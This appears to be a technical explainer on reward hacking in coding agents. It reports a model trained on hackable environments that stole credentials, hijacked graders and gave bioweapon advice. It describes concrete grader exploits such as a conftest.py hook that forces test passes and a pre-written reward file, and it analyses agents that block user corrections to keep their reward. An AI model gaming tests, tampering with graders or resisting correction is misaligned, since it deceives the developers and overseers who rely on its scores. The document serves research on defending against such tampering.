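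In August 2026, Anthropic ran a much larger experiment, described in *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained a model of the same class as Claude Opus on 80 production environments they knew were hackable. They think a normal training run could plausibly have produced a similar result if Anthropic had not invested heavily in preventing reward hacking.

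The resulting model, Hacker-Opus, was willing to tamper with its own reward function. In a simulation of the Hugging Face incident, it stole credentials, looked for the answer key on Hugging Face and tried to hijack the grader. In another simulation, it attacked outside infrastructure that it had described as real. It also gave advice on building biological weapons to satisfy a grader. The checkpoint that training started from never carried out an unauthorised attack in these tests.

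Hacker-Opus appeared aligned when there was no visible grader and no way to earn reward by misbehaving. Qi and colleagues found no sign that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or obtain reward beyond the current episode. Its misbehavior was therefore narrower than the general misalignment that MacDiarmid and colleagues reported. Hacker-Opus was also closer to a reward optimizer in Turner's sense than anything in the 2024 experiment, since it repeatedly gave up the task to get the score and its reasoning focused heavily on satisfying the grader.

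Comparing Hacker-Opus with its starting checkpoint can't separate the effect of rewarded hacking from the effect of extensive further reinforcement learning. That would require training another copy for as long on repaired versions of the same environments. The result is still worrying for developers who rely on ordinary alignment tests, because Hacker-Opus was very hard to recognise as misaligned from those tests alone.

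### Hacks copied between agents

An agent that would never have tried a hack may copy one from another agent's work. Hu and colleagues gave other models up to ten submissions from one of their trained agents to use as references when writing their own code. All of these submissions had passed the weak grader on other tasks. The table shows how often models given ten references submitted code with a confirmed hack. A hack was confirmed if the submission contained one of the three tricks, passed the weak grader and failed the strict one.

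| Recipient | References from the agent that mainly added a configuration file | References from the agent that mainly ended the process early |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9% | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5% | 14.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 40.9% | 15.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4% | 12.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 0.0% |

The configuration file spread more easily than the bare exit command, probably because the file looks like ordinary test infrastructure, while the command has no apparent connection to the problem. The recipients' rates may therefore be high partly because they failed to recognise the hack. Some weaker models may have had low rates only because they lacked the skill to reproduce it.

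The source agents passed on almost no hacks unless they had both the synthetic documents and reinforcement learning. This fits the calculation for the group of eight, in which an edit spreads only if some rollout tries it and the grader then rewards it.

Hu and colleagues also passed code along chains of agents. Only the first recipient saw the original agent's work. Honest solutions generally diluted the hacks, but on hard tasks the hacks persisted in several chains. In chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents, the early exit became more common with each step, and the comments justifying it became more frequent and more persuasive.

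The recipients in these experiments did not learn from the reward, so they stopped copying when the interaction ended. In a training run where agents can read one another's passing code, the grader would also reward the copies. Many agents could then copy their first tampering edit from the one agent that discovered it, so a low rate of spontaneous tampering would offer much less protection.

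## Scoring with the grader as it stood before the agent acted

Editing a test earns an agent reward in training because the scoring program runs the edited version. If it ran the original tests, the edit would earn nothing. Theorists arrived at the same idea while studying programs that can rewrite their own code, including the part that defines their goal.

### From the Gödel machine to a new objective

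Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that can rewrite any part of itself. It starts with an ordinary problem-solving routine and a second routine that searches for proofs. The second routine uses axioms about the hardware, the program's own code and a utility function, typically the expected sum of rewards over the rest of the program's lifetime. The program rewrites its code only after proving that the change gives higher utility than leaving the code as it is.

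Schmidhuber's Gödel machine could replace its utility function with one that always returns the maximum, but only if it first proved the change useful "according to the present utility function". Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) quotes that phrase from a paper by Schmidhuber, and shows that an agent which judges changes this way has an optimal policy that never modifies its utility function. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) proves that all of such an agent's optimal policies are essentially non-modifying. A designer needs the stronger result because the agent might follow any of its optimal policies.

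In one example, an agent plays chess through a text interface and receives reward for legal moves and wins. A bug in the interface lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. If the agent judges the future by the utility function it will have then, it should use the bug at once. If it judges the future by its current utility function, it should leave the bug alone, because its later self would stop trying to win at chess.

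A designer could instead penalise every self-modification. Everitt, Filan and colleagues point out that some modifications are useful, such as ones that make the program faster, and that it may be hard to permit only those. A penalty for every change to a test file would have the same drawback.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues write Schmidhuber's idea as a change to one index. Suppose an agent is choosing an action at time k, and the episode ends at time m. The two objectives are the expected values of these sums:

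- Standard objective: R(Sₖ₊₁; Θₖ₊₁) + R(Sₖ₊₂; Θₖ₊₂) + … + R(Sₘ; Θₘ)
- Current-reward-function objective: R(Sₖ₊₁; Θₖ) + R(Sₖ₊₂; Θₖ) + … + R(Sₘ; Θₖ)

The standard agent scores each future state with the reward function that will be in force at that time, while the redesigned agent scores every future state with the reward function in force when it decides. In the date-parsing task, Θₖ contains the ten original tests. If the date-parsing function is still broken in some future and the tests expect the wrong dates, the standard agent scores that future 1 and the redesigned agent scores it 0. Both agents score a future with a repaired function 1.

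To act on this objective, the agent needs a model that predicts future states and a way to compute the reward that the current reward function would give them. For each available policy, it predicts the resulting states and adds up their rewards under Θₖ. It then takes the first action of the policy with the highest total. At the next step, it repeats the calculation with the reward function in force at that point. The simplest version of this procedure doesn't predict the future reward function.

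Coding agents are not trained this way. Everitt, Kumar and Hutter expect that developers could fairly easily convert most algorithms that plan with a predictive model, but that model-free algorithms, which learn without one, may be harder to convert. GRPO is model-free, and so was the gridworld agent that they trained. That agent learned to estimate the future numbers of rocks and diamonds in the goal area, and it maximised whichever one the current reward description specified. This worked because the reward could take only two forms, whereas a test file can take far too many for anyone to train a separate estimate for each.

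### Claim 3 and its two assumptions

The objective doesn't specify whether an agent acting at time k should plan for the fact that it may have a different reward function at time k + 1. A TI-ignoring agent plans as if it would choose all its later actions by the reward function it has at time k. An agent that plans for the change may want to keep its reward function as it is, even when its designers want to correct it.

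Everitt, Hutter and colleagues claim (Claim 3) that a TI-ignoring agent has no instrumental goal of influencing its reward function if that function is private and state-based. Their argument uses the path rule. Θₖ is set before the agent chooses Aₖ, so no path runs from Aₖ to Θₖ. The agent can affect Θₖ₊₁, but no path runs from Θₖ₊₁ to any of the rewards the agent adds up.

Each assumption removes an arrow that would otherwise create such a path. A reward function is private if it does not directly affect the state, so there is no arrow from Θₜ to a later S. Suppose a project updates its website automatically whenever the tests in its repository pass, and the original grader rewards the agent for a working live website. An agent with a good fix might find that an unreliable, unrelated test is blocking the update, and that deleting the test would let it through. The deletion raises the agent's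 reward under Θₖ, even though the agent has no interest in a different grader, because the test file controls something in the world that Θₖ rewards.

A reward function is state-based if the reward for time t depends only on the state Sₜ and not on Θₜ, the reward function in force at that time. A designer could easily break this condition by saving the scoring script but not the tests. If the saved script runs the test file in the project directory, the saved reward function Θₖ depends on Θₜ, and the agent can again increase its reward by rewriting the tests. The same problem arises if the saved script gives a bonus for the share of the code that the project's own tests run, because the agent can write tests that run every line and check nothing.

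Everitt, Hutter and colleagues say these assumptions are easy to miss without a causal model, and accept that many settings will not fully satisfy them.

Claim 3 is only that a TI-ignoring agent has no reason to change its reward function. The agent also has no reason to avoid changing it by accident. This explains an apparent conflict with the 2016 paper, which concluded that self-modification is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the consequences and judges the future by its current utility function. The TI-ignoring agent does not meet the first condition. Its designers accept the risk of accidents in exchange for an agent that does not resist correction.

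Claim 3 also does not cover the inputs to the reward function. In the chess example, the agent's initial utility function is the reward signal it receives. The agent would not use the bug to replace that function, but it would use a different bug that let it set the signal. Likewise, scoring with a saved copy of the grader helps little if the grader reads a timer or a result file that the agent controls.

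### A frozen grader for training

A training program can apply the same scoring rule without turning the model into a planner:

1. Before the rollout, save the tests, the runner and its configuration, the scoring script, and an image of the environment in which they run.
2. Give the agent its own copy of the project, tests included, and let it run or edit anything there.
3. When the agent finishes, stop its container and copy out only the files that the task permits it to deliver. In the date-parsing task, this is the source file that contains the broken function.
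4. Start a clean container from the saved image, put the delivered file in place and run the saved grader.
5. Use the resulting score, and no other, to update the model.

The score is R(Sₘ; Θ₁), where Sₘ is the finished project and Θ₁ is the grader at the start. The sum of rewards has only this one term because the agent receives a single reward at the end of the rollout.

We can now rescore the group of eight rollouts. The seven honest failures still get 0. The eighth agent rewrote the three failing tests, but its edited test file stays in the old container. It left the function unchanged, so its submission fails three of the ten original tests and also gets 0. Every score equals the mean, so every advantage is 0 and the update leaves the test edit's probability in the toy policy at 5%. With the editable grader, the same group gave the test edit an advantage of 2.65 and raised its probability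 from 5% to 9.2%.

The saved grader therefore stops rewarding the edit, but in this group it does not discourage it. For that, some rollout has to succeed. Suppose that six of the eight fail honestly, one edits the tests and one repairs the function. With the editable grader, the edit and the repair both score 1 and each has an advantage of 1.73. With the saved grader, the repair gets 2.65 and the edit gets −0.38, the same as an honest failure. One update of the toy policy then gives these probabilities:

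| Behaviour | Before | After, editable grader | After, saved grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails honestly | 94% | 89.1% | 92.0% |
| Edits the tests | 5% | 9.1% | 6.2% |
| Repairs the function | 1% | 1.8% | 1.8% |

Test edits become slightly more common even though the update counts them as failures. The toy policy's number for editing falls, but its number for honest failure falls six times as far, because six rollouts failed honestly, so some of the probability that honest failure loses goes to editing. If such updates continue, edits climb to about 15% of rollouts and then decline towards zero. Repairs make up roughly a quarter of rollouts when edits peak. With the editable grader, edits would have taken over.

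The figures are specific to the toy policy, but an agent may keep editing tests for a while after a developer switches to a saved grader partway through training. Continued editing doesn't prove that the edits still increase the reward.

### Does this count as a current-reward-function objective?

The scoring rule is the same as in the theory, with k fixed at the start of the rollout, but the protection is different. A planning agent calculates its scores before it acts, using an existing reward function, so its later actions can't change the calculation. In training, the program computes the score after the agent has finished, using a copy of the grader stored on disk throughout the rollout. If any command available to the agent can change that copy, the diagram gains a path from the action through the saved copy to the reward.

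Suppose both kinds of agent know about a hole in the sandbox that leads to the saved copy of the tests. The planner gains nothing by using it, because rewriting the copy would not repair the date function, and the original tests would still give a broken function 0. For a model in training, a rollout that uses the hole to rewrite the saved tests scores 1. If the other seven rollouts fail, it gets an advantage of 2.65, the same as the test edit got when the tests were in the agent's own directory.

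The design therefore combines an objective, which determines which version of the grader counts, with isolation, which ensures that the program uses that version. The guarantee for the planner holds however capable the agent becomes, but the guarantee for training holds only while the agent can't reach the saved copy or the machinery around it. The doubts of Everitt, Hutter and colleagues about isolating a reward function from a capable agent therefore apply to the training guarantee.

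Scoring with a saved copy of the grader still makes isolation easier. A designer who relies only on restricting file access has to decide which files the agent may touch, and the agent will have good reason to edit some of them. With a saved grader, the agent can add print statements to a test or delete a test script while tidying up, and its score will not change. The designer has to protect the saved copy, which the agent never needs to see, and the short list of files that pass from one container to the other.

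The model also has no information about which version of the grader scores it. The update does not make the model indifferent to its grader, as the planner is. The model may have learned to edit tests in an earlier environment or from text, and it can carry that habit into a task where the edit no longer raises its reward. This kind of training only avoids reinforcing tampering, which is a much weaker result than Claim 3.

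### Files that survive the reset

Many graders restore the tests before scoring, but some restore too little. Wang and colleagues show that this makes SWE-bench easy to attack. The benchmark applies the agent's patch in a container and runs the tests there. It resets the test files that the original fix changed, but not other files that the agent created.

The testing tool pytest automatically loads any conftest.py file at the root of a project. An agent can add one, and it survives the reset. A nine-line version registers a hook that changes each test's reported outcome to a pass. The restored original tests still run, but the benchmark marks almost every task as solved.

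In the formal model, Θ includes everything that determines how the tests run and how their results reach the score. The reset restored only the test files, which left the rest of the grader open to tampering. A list of permitted outputs would have stopped this attack by keeping the added file out of the clean container.

A list of permitted outputs cannot stop every attack of this kind, because the delivered source file also runs inside the grader. An agent could put similar code in the date-parsing module. Even the theoretical planner would have reason to do so if it predicted its reward by simulating the saved grader on the finished project, because the grader would return 1. Claim 3 rules out a motive to change the agent's future reward function, but not a motive to write a project that takes over the current one when it runs.

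Wang and colleagues found the flaw while building BenchJack, a system that uses a coding agent to audit a benchmark. The agent works out how the benchmark computes its scores, looks for eight kinds of flaw, and then writes an exploit meant to get the highest possible score without solving any task. The exploit may use only information and actions available to a model during a normal evaluation.

BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks, and its exploits got near-perfect scores on nine of them. In FrontierSWE, for example, the agent and the grader run one after the other in the same sandbox, and the grader writes the reward to a file. An agent can write a winning reward to that file in advance, and if the test script stops early, the benchmark reads that reward. This is input tampering, and it works even if the grader's code is unchanged.

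These results measure what a determined attacker can do, not how often an ordinary agent would do it. They still matter for training, where a single rollout that succeeds by chance may be enough to start reinforcing the behavior.

Wang and colleagues also had a coding agent patch each benchmark, then ran BenchJack again. The patches stopped nearly all the original exploits, but BenchJack found new ones. The share of tasks it could hack fell by more than half on only four benchmarks, and SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly vulnerable. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the benchmarks' original designs. If the agent's code and the grader share a process or a container, a patch can block one route between them but leaves the others. On the four better-designed benchmarks, three rounds of attack and repair brought the hackable share below 10%. On two of those it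 reached zero, meaning that BenchJack could no longer find an exploit, though this doesn't prove that none exists.

### A separate workspace for the grader

Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, tested a design very close to the frozen grader and measured how much of the protection comes from the separate workspace. Their system first runs a known correct solution in a throwaway container, records which files change, and uses that record to draft a list of permitted outputs. From then on, the grader runs in its own sandbox and receives only the files on the list.

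The system then tries to break the result. One model, the hacker, reads the grader's source code and gets three attempts per round to earn full reward without doing the task. If it succeeds, another, the fixer, proposes a change to the grader, to the agent's environment or to the list of outputs. The system accepts the change only if it passes three checks:

- A reviewer confirms that the change has not weakened the tests or altered the task.
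- All the known legitimate solutions still pass.
- A fresh agent that has seen neither the grader nor a solution can still complete the task.

This can continue for up to 15 rounds. On Terminal Bench, a set of command-line tasks, Zeng and colleagues used a relatively weak model, GPT-5.6-Luna, to make the repairs and then had stronger models attack the repaired versions. The table gives results for Claude Opus 5 on 102 tasks, with three attempts per task in each condition. The first three rows show how often it earned full reward by cheating when told to cheat, and the last shows how often it passed when told to solve the task.

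| Condition | Shared workspace | After separation | After repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told to cheat, no further help | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Told to cheat, given a list of known exploits | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| Told to cheat, given the grader's source code | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |
| Told to solve the task | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |

Separation was most effective against the known exploits, because most of them replace a program that the grader later uses, such as the Python interpreter or the package installer. After separation, the grader uses its own. When Zeng and colleagues applied the repairs without separating the workspaces, the known exploits still worked in 82.0% of attempts.

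Separation made almost no difference to an attacker that could read the grader. Such an attacker doesn't need to touch the grader, because it can look for deliverable files that satisfy or subvert the checks. Even after the repairs, it succeeded on 71.6% of the tasks in at least one of three attempts. This figure is more worrying for training than the 63.1% per attempt, because the model may try each task many times and the update can reinforce a single success. But the attackers were told to cheat and this one had the source code, so the rates are weak evidence of how often a model in training would find the same exploits by itself.

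The first list of permitted outputs often allowed too much. One task asked for a fix to Astropy, an astronomy library, and the initial list included the whole project directory. The grader ran in a fresh container, but the agent's versions of the tests were copied in with the directory and replaced the real ones. The first repair limited the transfer to the one source file and added the grader's own tests. The hacker then used the source file to disable the comparison function the tests used. When the fixer wrote a separate comparison function, the hacker overwrote it from inside the submitted code, and the fixer moved the comparisons into the tests. Further rounds dealt with invented answers, skipped tests and early exits. Opus 5 failed all three of its attempts against the final version, even with the source code.

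A list can also be too strict. For a task that asked for a command-line image classifier, the fixer cut the list down to the expected outputs, and all 11 known solutions still passed. But a fresh agent wrote a legitimate solution that depended on a file missing from the list, so it failed in the grader's sandbox. The third check caught the mistake, and the fixer added the file. With none of the three checks, the rate of honest success fell from 91.2% to 71.2%. Training on those graders would have withheld reward from a good deal of correct work.

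The system's model calls cost little. Zeng and colleagues estimate $152.59 for the 105 Terminal Bench tasks on which they ran it, or $1.45 per task. The average was $1.65 on SETA, a collection of automatically generated terminal tasks, and $4.42 on KernelBench, where agents write fast programs for graphics processors. These estimates exclude some calls, including those for reviewing patches. A cheaper version, which collected attacks first and then made a single repair, cost $0.24 per Terminal Bench task, but Opus 5 with the source code still beat this version in at least 72.5% of attempts.

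Of 241 SETA tasks, Zeng and colleagues kept the 155 on which the known solution still worked after separation and GPT-5.6-Luna could still complete the task, so the success rates cover only those 155. On SETA, the repairs also lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate of honest success from 92.5% to 84.5%, a larger drop than any on Terminal Bench.

Zeng and colleagues leave training a model on the repaired graders to future work. Their results show that a separate workspace and repeated repairs make cheating harder for a model that sets out to cheat, but not whether a model trained with such a grader tampers less. Lu and colleagues' warning about hardening before training also applies, because the model may find an exploit during training that the hacker missed. The loop could run alongside training to look for such exploits, but the grader would then change between updates.

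### What a saved grader still rewards

One KernelBench task shows where protecting the grader ends and ordinary gaming begins. The agent had to write a faster program for averaging a large array of numbers. The first attack replaced the saved reference answers with zeros and returned zeros. The second read the saved answers and returned them, and the third altered the reference program while the submission was running. The repairs moved the reference files to where the submission could neither read nor change them.

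The next two attacks did not modify the grader. In the first, the program gave correct results during the correctness check, then returned zeros, which were quick to produce, while the grader measured its speed. The fixer made the grader check every timed result as well. The hacker's next program computed the right answer once, stored it, and returned it each time, which worked because the grader kept using the same input. The fixer then supplied a new input for every measurement, and the hacker's next three attempts failed. The later progress came from making the grader a better test of the task, not from isolating it better.

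In the date-parsing example, too, the saved grader still gives 1 to a function that hard-codes the three expected answers. If this is the only success in the group, it gets the full advantage of 2.65.

An agent can also pass by using leaked answers. If it copies a correct fix from the project's history, no version of the tests can distinguish that fix from one the agent worked out. NetArena, one of the benchmarks in the BenchJack audit, had published all 5,000 questions and answers for one of its applications in its own repository. Wang and colleagues note that isolation cannot help in such a case, since an agent can look up each answer and submit it to an untouched grader. The designers have to remove the answers or write new tasks.

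Saving the tests preserves any errors in them. In the earlier example, a test required a message to contain a typo. An agent that spells the message correctly and corrects the test would pass with an editable grader. With a saved grader it gets 0, while an agent that copies the typo gets 1. The quality of the original tests therefore matters more when the grader is saved, because a well-meaning agent can no longer correct them.

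Some flaws are easy to find before the grader is saved. When scoring hit an error in MLE-bench, a benchmark of machine learning competitions, the grader recorded no score, and later steps did not treat the missing score as a failure. A malformed submission could therefore avoid failing. Wang and colleagues suggest testing every task with an agent that submits nothing. If it scores above zero on any task, the scoring logic has a gap. This test catches only the crudest errors, but it doesn't require a capable attacker.

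When the agent's task is to write tests, copying only source code into the clean container discards its work. The designer can instead save a correct version of the program and several versions with known bugs, and reward tests that pass on the first and fail on the others. These saved programs belong to Θ₁. The agent can still game the reward by writing tests that detect only the bugs in the saved versions. Zeng and colleagues describe a related tool from Meta, which creates faulty versions of a program that the existing tests miss and then generates tests to catch them.

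## Graders that change while the agent works

A saved grader does not include later changes to the tests, even those the user makes on purpose. Suppose one of the three day-first tests in the date-parsing task wrongly expects 15 March for the input "14/03/2026". After the agent has started, the user corrects the expected date to 14 March. The agent might deliver a plain repair, which reads every date correctly, or a special-cased repair, which returns 15 March for that one input.

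| Delivered function | Score under the old tests | Score under the corrected tests |
|---|---|---|
| Plain repair | 0 | 1 |
| Special-cased repair | 1 | 0 |

Suppose the agent follows the correction and writes a plain repair in six of eight rollouts, and ignores it and writes a special-cased repair in the other two. If the training program scores the rollouts with the old tests, each special-cased repair gets an advantage of 1.73 and each plain repair gets −0.58. With the corrected tests, each plain repair gets 0.58 and each special-cased repair gets −1.73. So a developer who freezes the grader but lets users make corrections trains the agent to ignore those corrections.

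Running whatever tests are in the project at the end would bring back the original problem, because the agent's edits would count too. The designers need a grader that includes the user's changes but not the agent's.

### Planning for a correction

An agent that plans with a current-reward-function objective has a related problem, which theorists call time-inconsistent behaviour. It starts writing the special case because it judges finished projects by the old tests, then removes it when it begins judging them by the corrected tests. In the rocks-and-diamonds gridworld, such an agent may push rocks into the goal area and later remove them to make room for diamonds.

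Suppose the correction will arrive through a shared repository, and the agent can block it by turning off the script that fetches updates. At the outset, both kinds of agent judge their options by the old tests:

- A TI-considering agent predicts that if the correction arrives, it will later deliver the plain repair, which the old tests score 0. If it blocks the correction, it will deliver the special case, which they score 1. It turns off the script.
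- A TI-ignoring agent plans as if it will go on choosing by the old tests whatever happens. Both options are worth 1, so it has no reason to touch the script. When the correction arrives, it switches to the plain repair.

The TI-considering agent influences the later grader in order to control its own later action, along the path A₁ → Θ₂ → A₂ → S₃ → R₃. In Claim 2, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues state that the only instrumental goal such an agent may have for its reward function is to preserve it, provided that the function is private, state-based and uninformative. "Uninformative" means that the reward function carries no information about how the world will change. Without this condition, an agent might break a test just to see how soon the user repairs it, and so learn how closely anyone is watching.

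Here, "preserving" means ensuring that every policy that is optimal under the later reward function is also optimal under the present one. If the user adds an eleventh test and the agent can pass all eleven, it has no incentive to block the change, because any solution that passes all eleven also passes the original ten. The user can therefore make this agent's tests stricter, but may not be able to correct a wrong one.

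The TI-ignoring agent accepts the correction but cannot prepare for it. If the user announces that the test will change tomorrow, the agent still spends today on the special case.

### Agents that can rewrite their own goals

Everitt, Filan and colleagues had already proved similar results in 2016 for agents that can change themselves in any way at any time and know what each change does. They compared three kinds of agent that differ in how they evaluate the future.

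| Agent | Utility function it judges by | Policy it expects to follow later | Attitude to changing itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The future one | Either | Seeks it |
| Ignorant | The current one | The current one | Indifferent |
| Realistic | The current one | The future one | Avoids harmful changes |

Theorem 14 covers the hedonistic agent. Utility at each step lies between 0 and 1 and is multiplied by γ for each step of delay, so the total can't exceed 1/(1 − γ), or 10 if γ is 0.9. If the agent installs a utility function that always returns 1, it gets this maximum, so no other policy is worth more to it. For a coding agent scored by whatever tests it leaves behind, the equivalent is a test file that passes any code.

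By Theorem 15, two policies that differ only in how they modify the agent have the same value to an ignorant agent. Such an agent may damage itself without seeing the consequences. Designers accept this risk with a TI-ignoring agent.

Theorem 16 states that a realistic agent that starts with an optimal policy will only adopt policies that act equally well as judged by its original utility function. The proof shows that at each step, switching to a policy that would act worse after some possible observation lowers the agent's expected utility, so an optimal agent won't switch. The theorem covers only situations the agent reaches.

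This protects the original utility function, including any mistakes in it. Everitt, Filan and colleagues accept that a realistic agent will resist designers who try to correct it. They also say that an agent meant to learn its goals by updating its utility function would want to stop learning, and that an agent meant to explore might switch off its exploration. In the date-parsing task, the realistic agent is the TI-considering agent, which keeps the mistaken test.

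### Which learning algorithms resist correction

Designers rarely choose one of these value functions directly, since the learning algorithm may determine which one the agent uses. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) studies what agents learn when a supervisor, or damage to the agent, changes the actions they choose.

Q-learning estimates an action's value by assuming that the best available action will follow, so the estimate doesn't reflect any interference with the next action. Sarsa, another standard algorithm, uses a sampled next action instead. Virtual Sarsa samples this action from the agent's own policy, while Empirical Sarsa uses the action actually carried out. Evolution strategies compare whole policies by their total reward.

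In one experiment, agents chose between a simulated task and a real one. An agent earned 0 for doing the simulated task honestly and 1 for exploiting a flaw in the task's reward. In the real task, it earned 2 and 3 respectively. Whenever an agent entered the real task, a supervisor tested its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploited the flaw there, the supervisor aborted the real task and the agent received a reward of −3.

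| Algorithm | Task chosen | Behaviour in simulation | Behaviour in reality | Disabled the off switch in a separate game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, Virtual Sarsa | Real | Exploit | Exploit | No |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulated | Exploit | Exploit | Yes |
| Evolution strategies | Real | Honest | Exploit | Yes |

The supervisor kept catching the Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa agents, and they never adapted. Empirical Sarsa avoided the supervisor by choosing the simulated task, while evolution strategies found a policy that behaved well in the simulation and exploited the flaw in the real task. Langlois and Everitt say the agents with the lower reward are arguably preferable, because they make the flaw obvious. But the same failure to adapt is a disadvantage in a game where drinking whisky gives a small reward but makes later moves erratic. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa drank it, and the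 other two didn't.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues think these results suggest that some forms of Sarsa may be naturally TI-considering and that Q-learning may be naturally TI-ignoring. Earlier researchers had attributed the difference to whether an algorithm learns from its own policy's choices, but Virtual Sarsa learns from those choices and still ignores interference.

The experiments did not include GRPO. GRPO is probably closer to evolution strategies than to Q-learning, because it gives every action in a rollout the same advantage, based on the final score. If turning off the fetch script raises the score, the update reinforces turning it off. When the grader is a saved copy of the old tests, turning off the script would raise the score for any model that usually obeys the corrections it reads. The convergence proofs for the other algorithms don't transfer easily to language models,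 because they assume a table of values and an agent that tries every action in every state infinitely often.

### Learning what the user wants

An agent could plan for corrections and have no incentive to block them if its actions did not affect which reward function it expected to end up with. Theorists call a reward-learning process that meets this condition uninfluenceable. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues describe two ways to build one.

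In direct learning, the agent's reward is the intended reward R(Sₜ; Θ∗). The agent can't observe Θ∗, so it treats the tests and the user's corrections as evidence about it. Suppose that after reading the project the agent is 80% sure that the user wants 14 March. The plain repair then has an expected reward of 0.8 and the special case 0.2, so the agent writes the plain repair before any correction arrives.

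Suppose also that the user would correct the test with probability 0.95 if 14 March is right and 0.02 if it is not. When the correction arrives, Bayes' rule raises the agent's confidence from 80% to 0.76/0.764, or about 99.5%. If the agent had edited the test instead, the new text would have been equally likely whether or not 14 March was right, so the agent's confidence would have stayed at 80%.

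Claim 4 generalises this. If the user's data is private and uninformative about how the world will change, and the reward doesn't depend on the data, a direct learning agent's only instrumental goal for the data is to make it more informative about the intended reward function. In the gridworld, the agent goes to the user as soon as it can. A coding agent might ask the user which date is right, as most designers would want, or it might search the user's private messages for the answer. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues give the more extreme example of an agent that forcibly interrogates its user.

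A direct learning agent can also disregard a correction that it considers uninformative. This is useful when the user gave the correction by mistake, but an agent with a poor model of the user may disregard a correction that was right.

### An untouched copy with the user's changes

The other approach scores the agent's real work with the grader that would have existed if a fixed safe policy had acted in the agent's place. The agent can't influence this hypothetical grader, because it depends on what the safe policy would have done. Claim 5 is that, under the same three assumptions as Claim 2, the agent's only instrumental goal for its implemented reward function is to make that function more informative about the hypothetical one.

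If the safe policy is to do nothing, a training team can approximate this grader by starting from the frozen grader and applying the user's updates to the saved copy as they arrive. In the date-parsing task, the plain repair then scores 1 and the special case scores 0, even if the agent has turned off its own fetch script or rewritten every test in its workspace.

The copy differs from the theoretical design when the user changes a test because of something the agent did. Suppose the user corrects the mistaken test only after the agent reports it. The exact hypothetical grader would give the plain repair 0, because the mistake would have stayed if the agent had done nothing. The copy includes the correction and gives the repair 1. But it also includes any change the user makes because of a false report from the agent, so the agent can still get the reward by misleading the user.

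A better choice of safe policy narrows the gap. In the gridworld, an agent that does nothing never visits the user, so the hypothetical reward function would keep rewarding rocks. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues instead use a safe policy that goes to the user and stays there. For a coding agent, the equivalent might be a policy that truthfully reports suspected defects and changes nothing, so that corrections prompted by those reports count.

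Everitt, Hutter and colleagues also suggest making the agent ignore possible changes to the learning process itself. The agent would then have no reason to stop the team from replacing a faulty rule for applying updates with one that always returns the current grader.

### Ignoring reward gained through the tests

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) place both the saved grader and the hypothetical one in a more general framework. They call part of an environment delicate if designers can't easily specify a reward for it and an agent can easily do harm by influencing it on purpose. The implemented reward function can be delicate in this sense, because an altered version might no longer penalise the alteration.

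A path-specific objective gives the agent no credit for effects that pass through the delicate part. The designer chooses a default action, estimates how the delicate part would change after that action, and scores the agent's real action as if the delicate part had changed that way. If the designer treats the tests as delicate but not the code, the agent earns full reward for repairing the function and nothing for rewriting the tests.

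Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to estimate the delicate part. They count current-reward-function optimisation as an example of the first and counterfactual reward functions as an example of the second. The coding equivalents of these methods are approximate.

| Baseline | Version of the delicate part used for scoring | Coding equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed state | As it stands when the agent decides | Saved grader |
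| Policy | As it would develop under a trusted policy | Untouched copy with the user's updates |
| State | As it would develop under a rule that the designer supplies | Saved grader with planned changes, such as a library upgrade |

They illustrate the fixed version with an agent rewarded for reaching an ice cream. The long way earns 1. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push the person into the river. A standard agent pushes the person in and collects 10. The path-specific agent plans as if the person will stay on the path, so it takes the long way. When the experimenters made one action in ten random, the path-specific agent sometimes pushed the person in by accident and then took the short way, because the path was now clear.

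If a training team saves a new copy of the grader at every step and the agent accidentally deletes a test, the next copy will lack that test, and the agent could benefit from the deletion. Saving a single copy at the start avoids this.

The path-specific objective doesn't require the reward function to be private. In the earlier example of the project that updates its website only when its tests pass, deleting an unreliable test lets a good fix go live. A path-specific agent gets no credit for the live website, because the calculation assumes the test is still there and blocking the update.

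This calculation can be impossible from observed runs. In the date-parsing task, it may require combining the score of the agent's real code with the corrections the user would have made without seeing that code, and no single run supplies both. Farquhar and colleagues explain that effects over more than one step generally can't be identified by experiment, although a simulator can compute them. A container can rerun the program as often as necessary, but it can't reproduce the corrections the user would have made.

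Removing the incentive also doesn't prevent side effects. In a simulated recommender system, path-specific objectives slowed the drift in users' preferences without much loss of accuracy, but even random recommendations caused some drift. Farquhar and colleagues therefore require the delicate part to be stable, meaning that behaviour not aimed at it rarely harms it. They consider stability plausible for an isolated reward function but don't know how to prove it.

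If a designer penalised an agent for every difference between the tests and their baseline, the agent would gain by blocking the user's correction to the test file, unless the baseline already included it. Ward and colleagues describe a similar problem with user preferences, where a system penalised for any change in them has a reason to stop the user developing new interests.

### What each design has to know

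| Design | Required knowledge |
|---|---|
| TI-ignoring | How the agent's actions affect future states |
| TI-considering | The same, plus how they affect future graders |
| Direct learning | A prior over what the user might want, and the probability of each correction under each possibility |
| Counterfactual reward function | How the user would have updated the grader under the safe policy |
| Path-specific objective | Which parts are delicate, the causal graph, and how the delicate parts would develop after the default action |

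A training team can predict what code will do by running it, but it may have no user to study. Tasks taken from a project's history usually come with a fixed request and tests. Without updates, the untouched copy is just a saved grader. A team could have a language model play the user, but the team would then learn how the simulated user makes corrections, not whether real users do the same.

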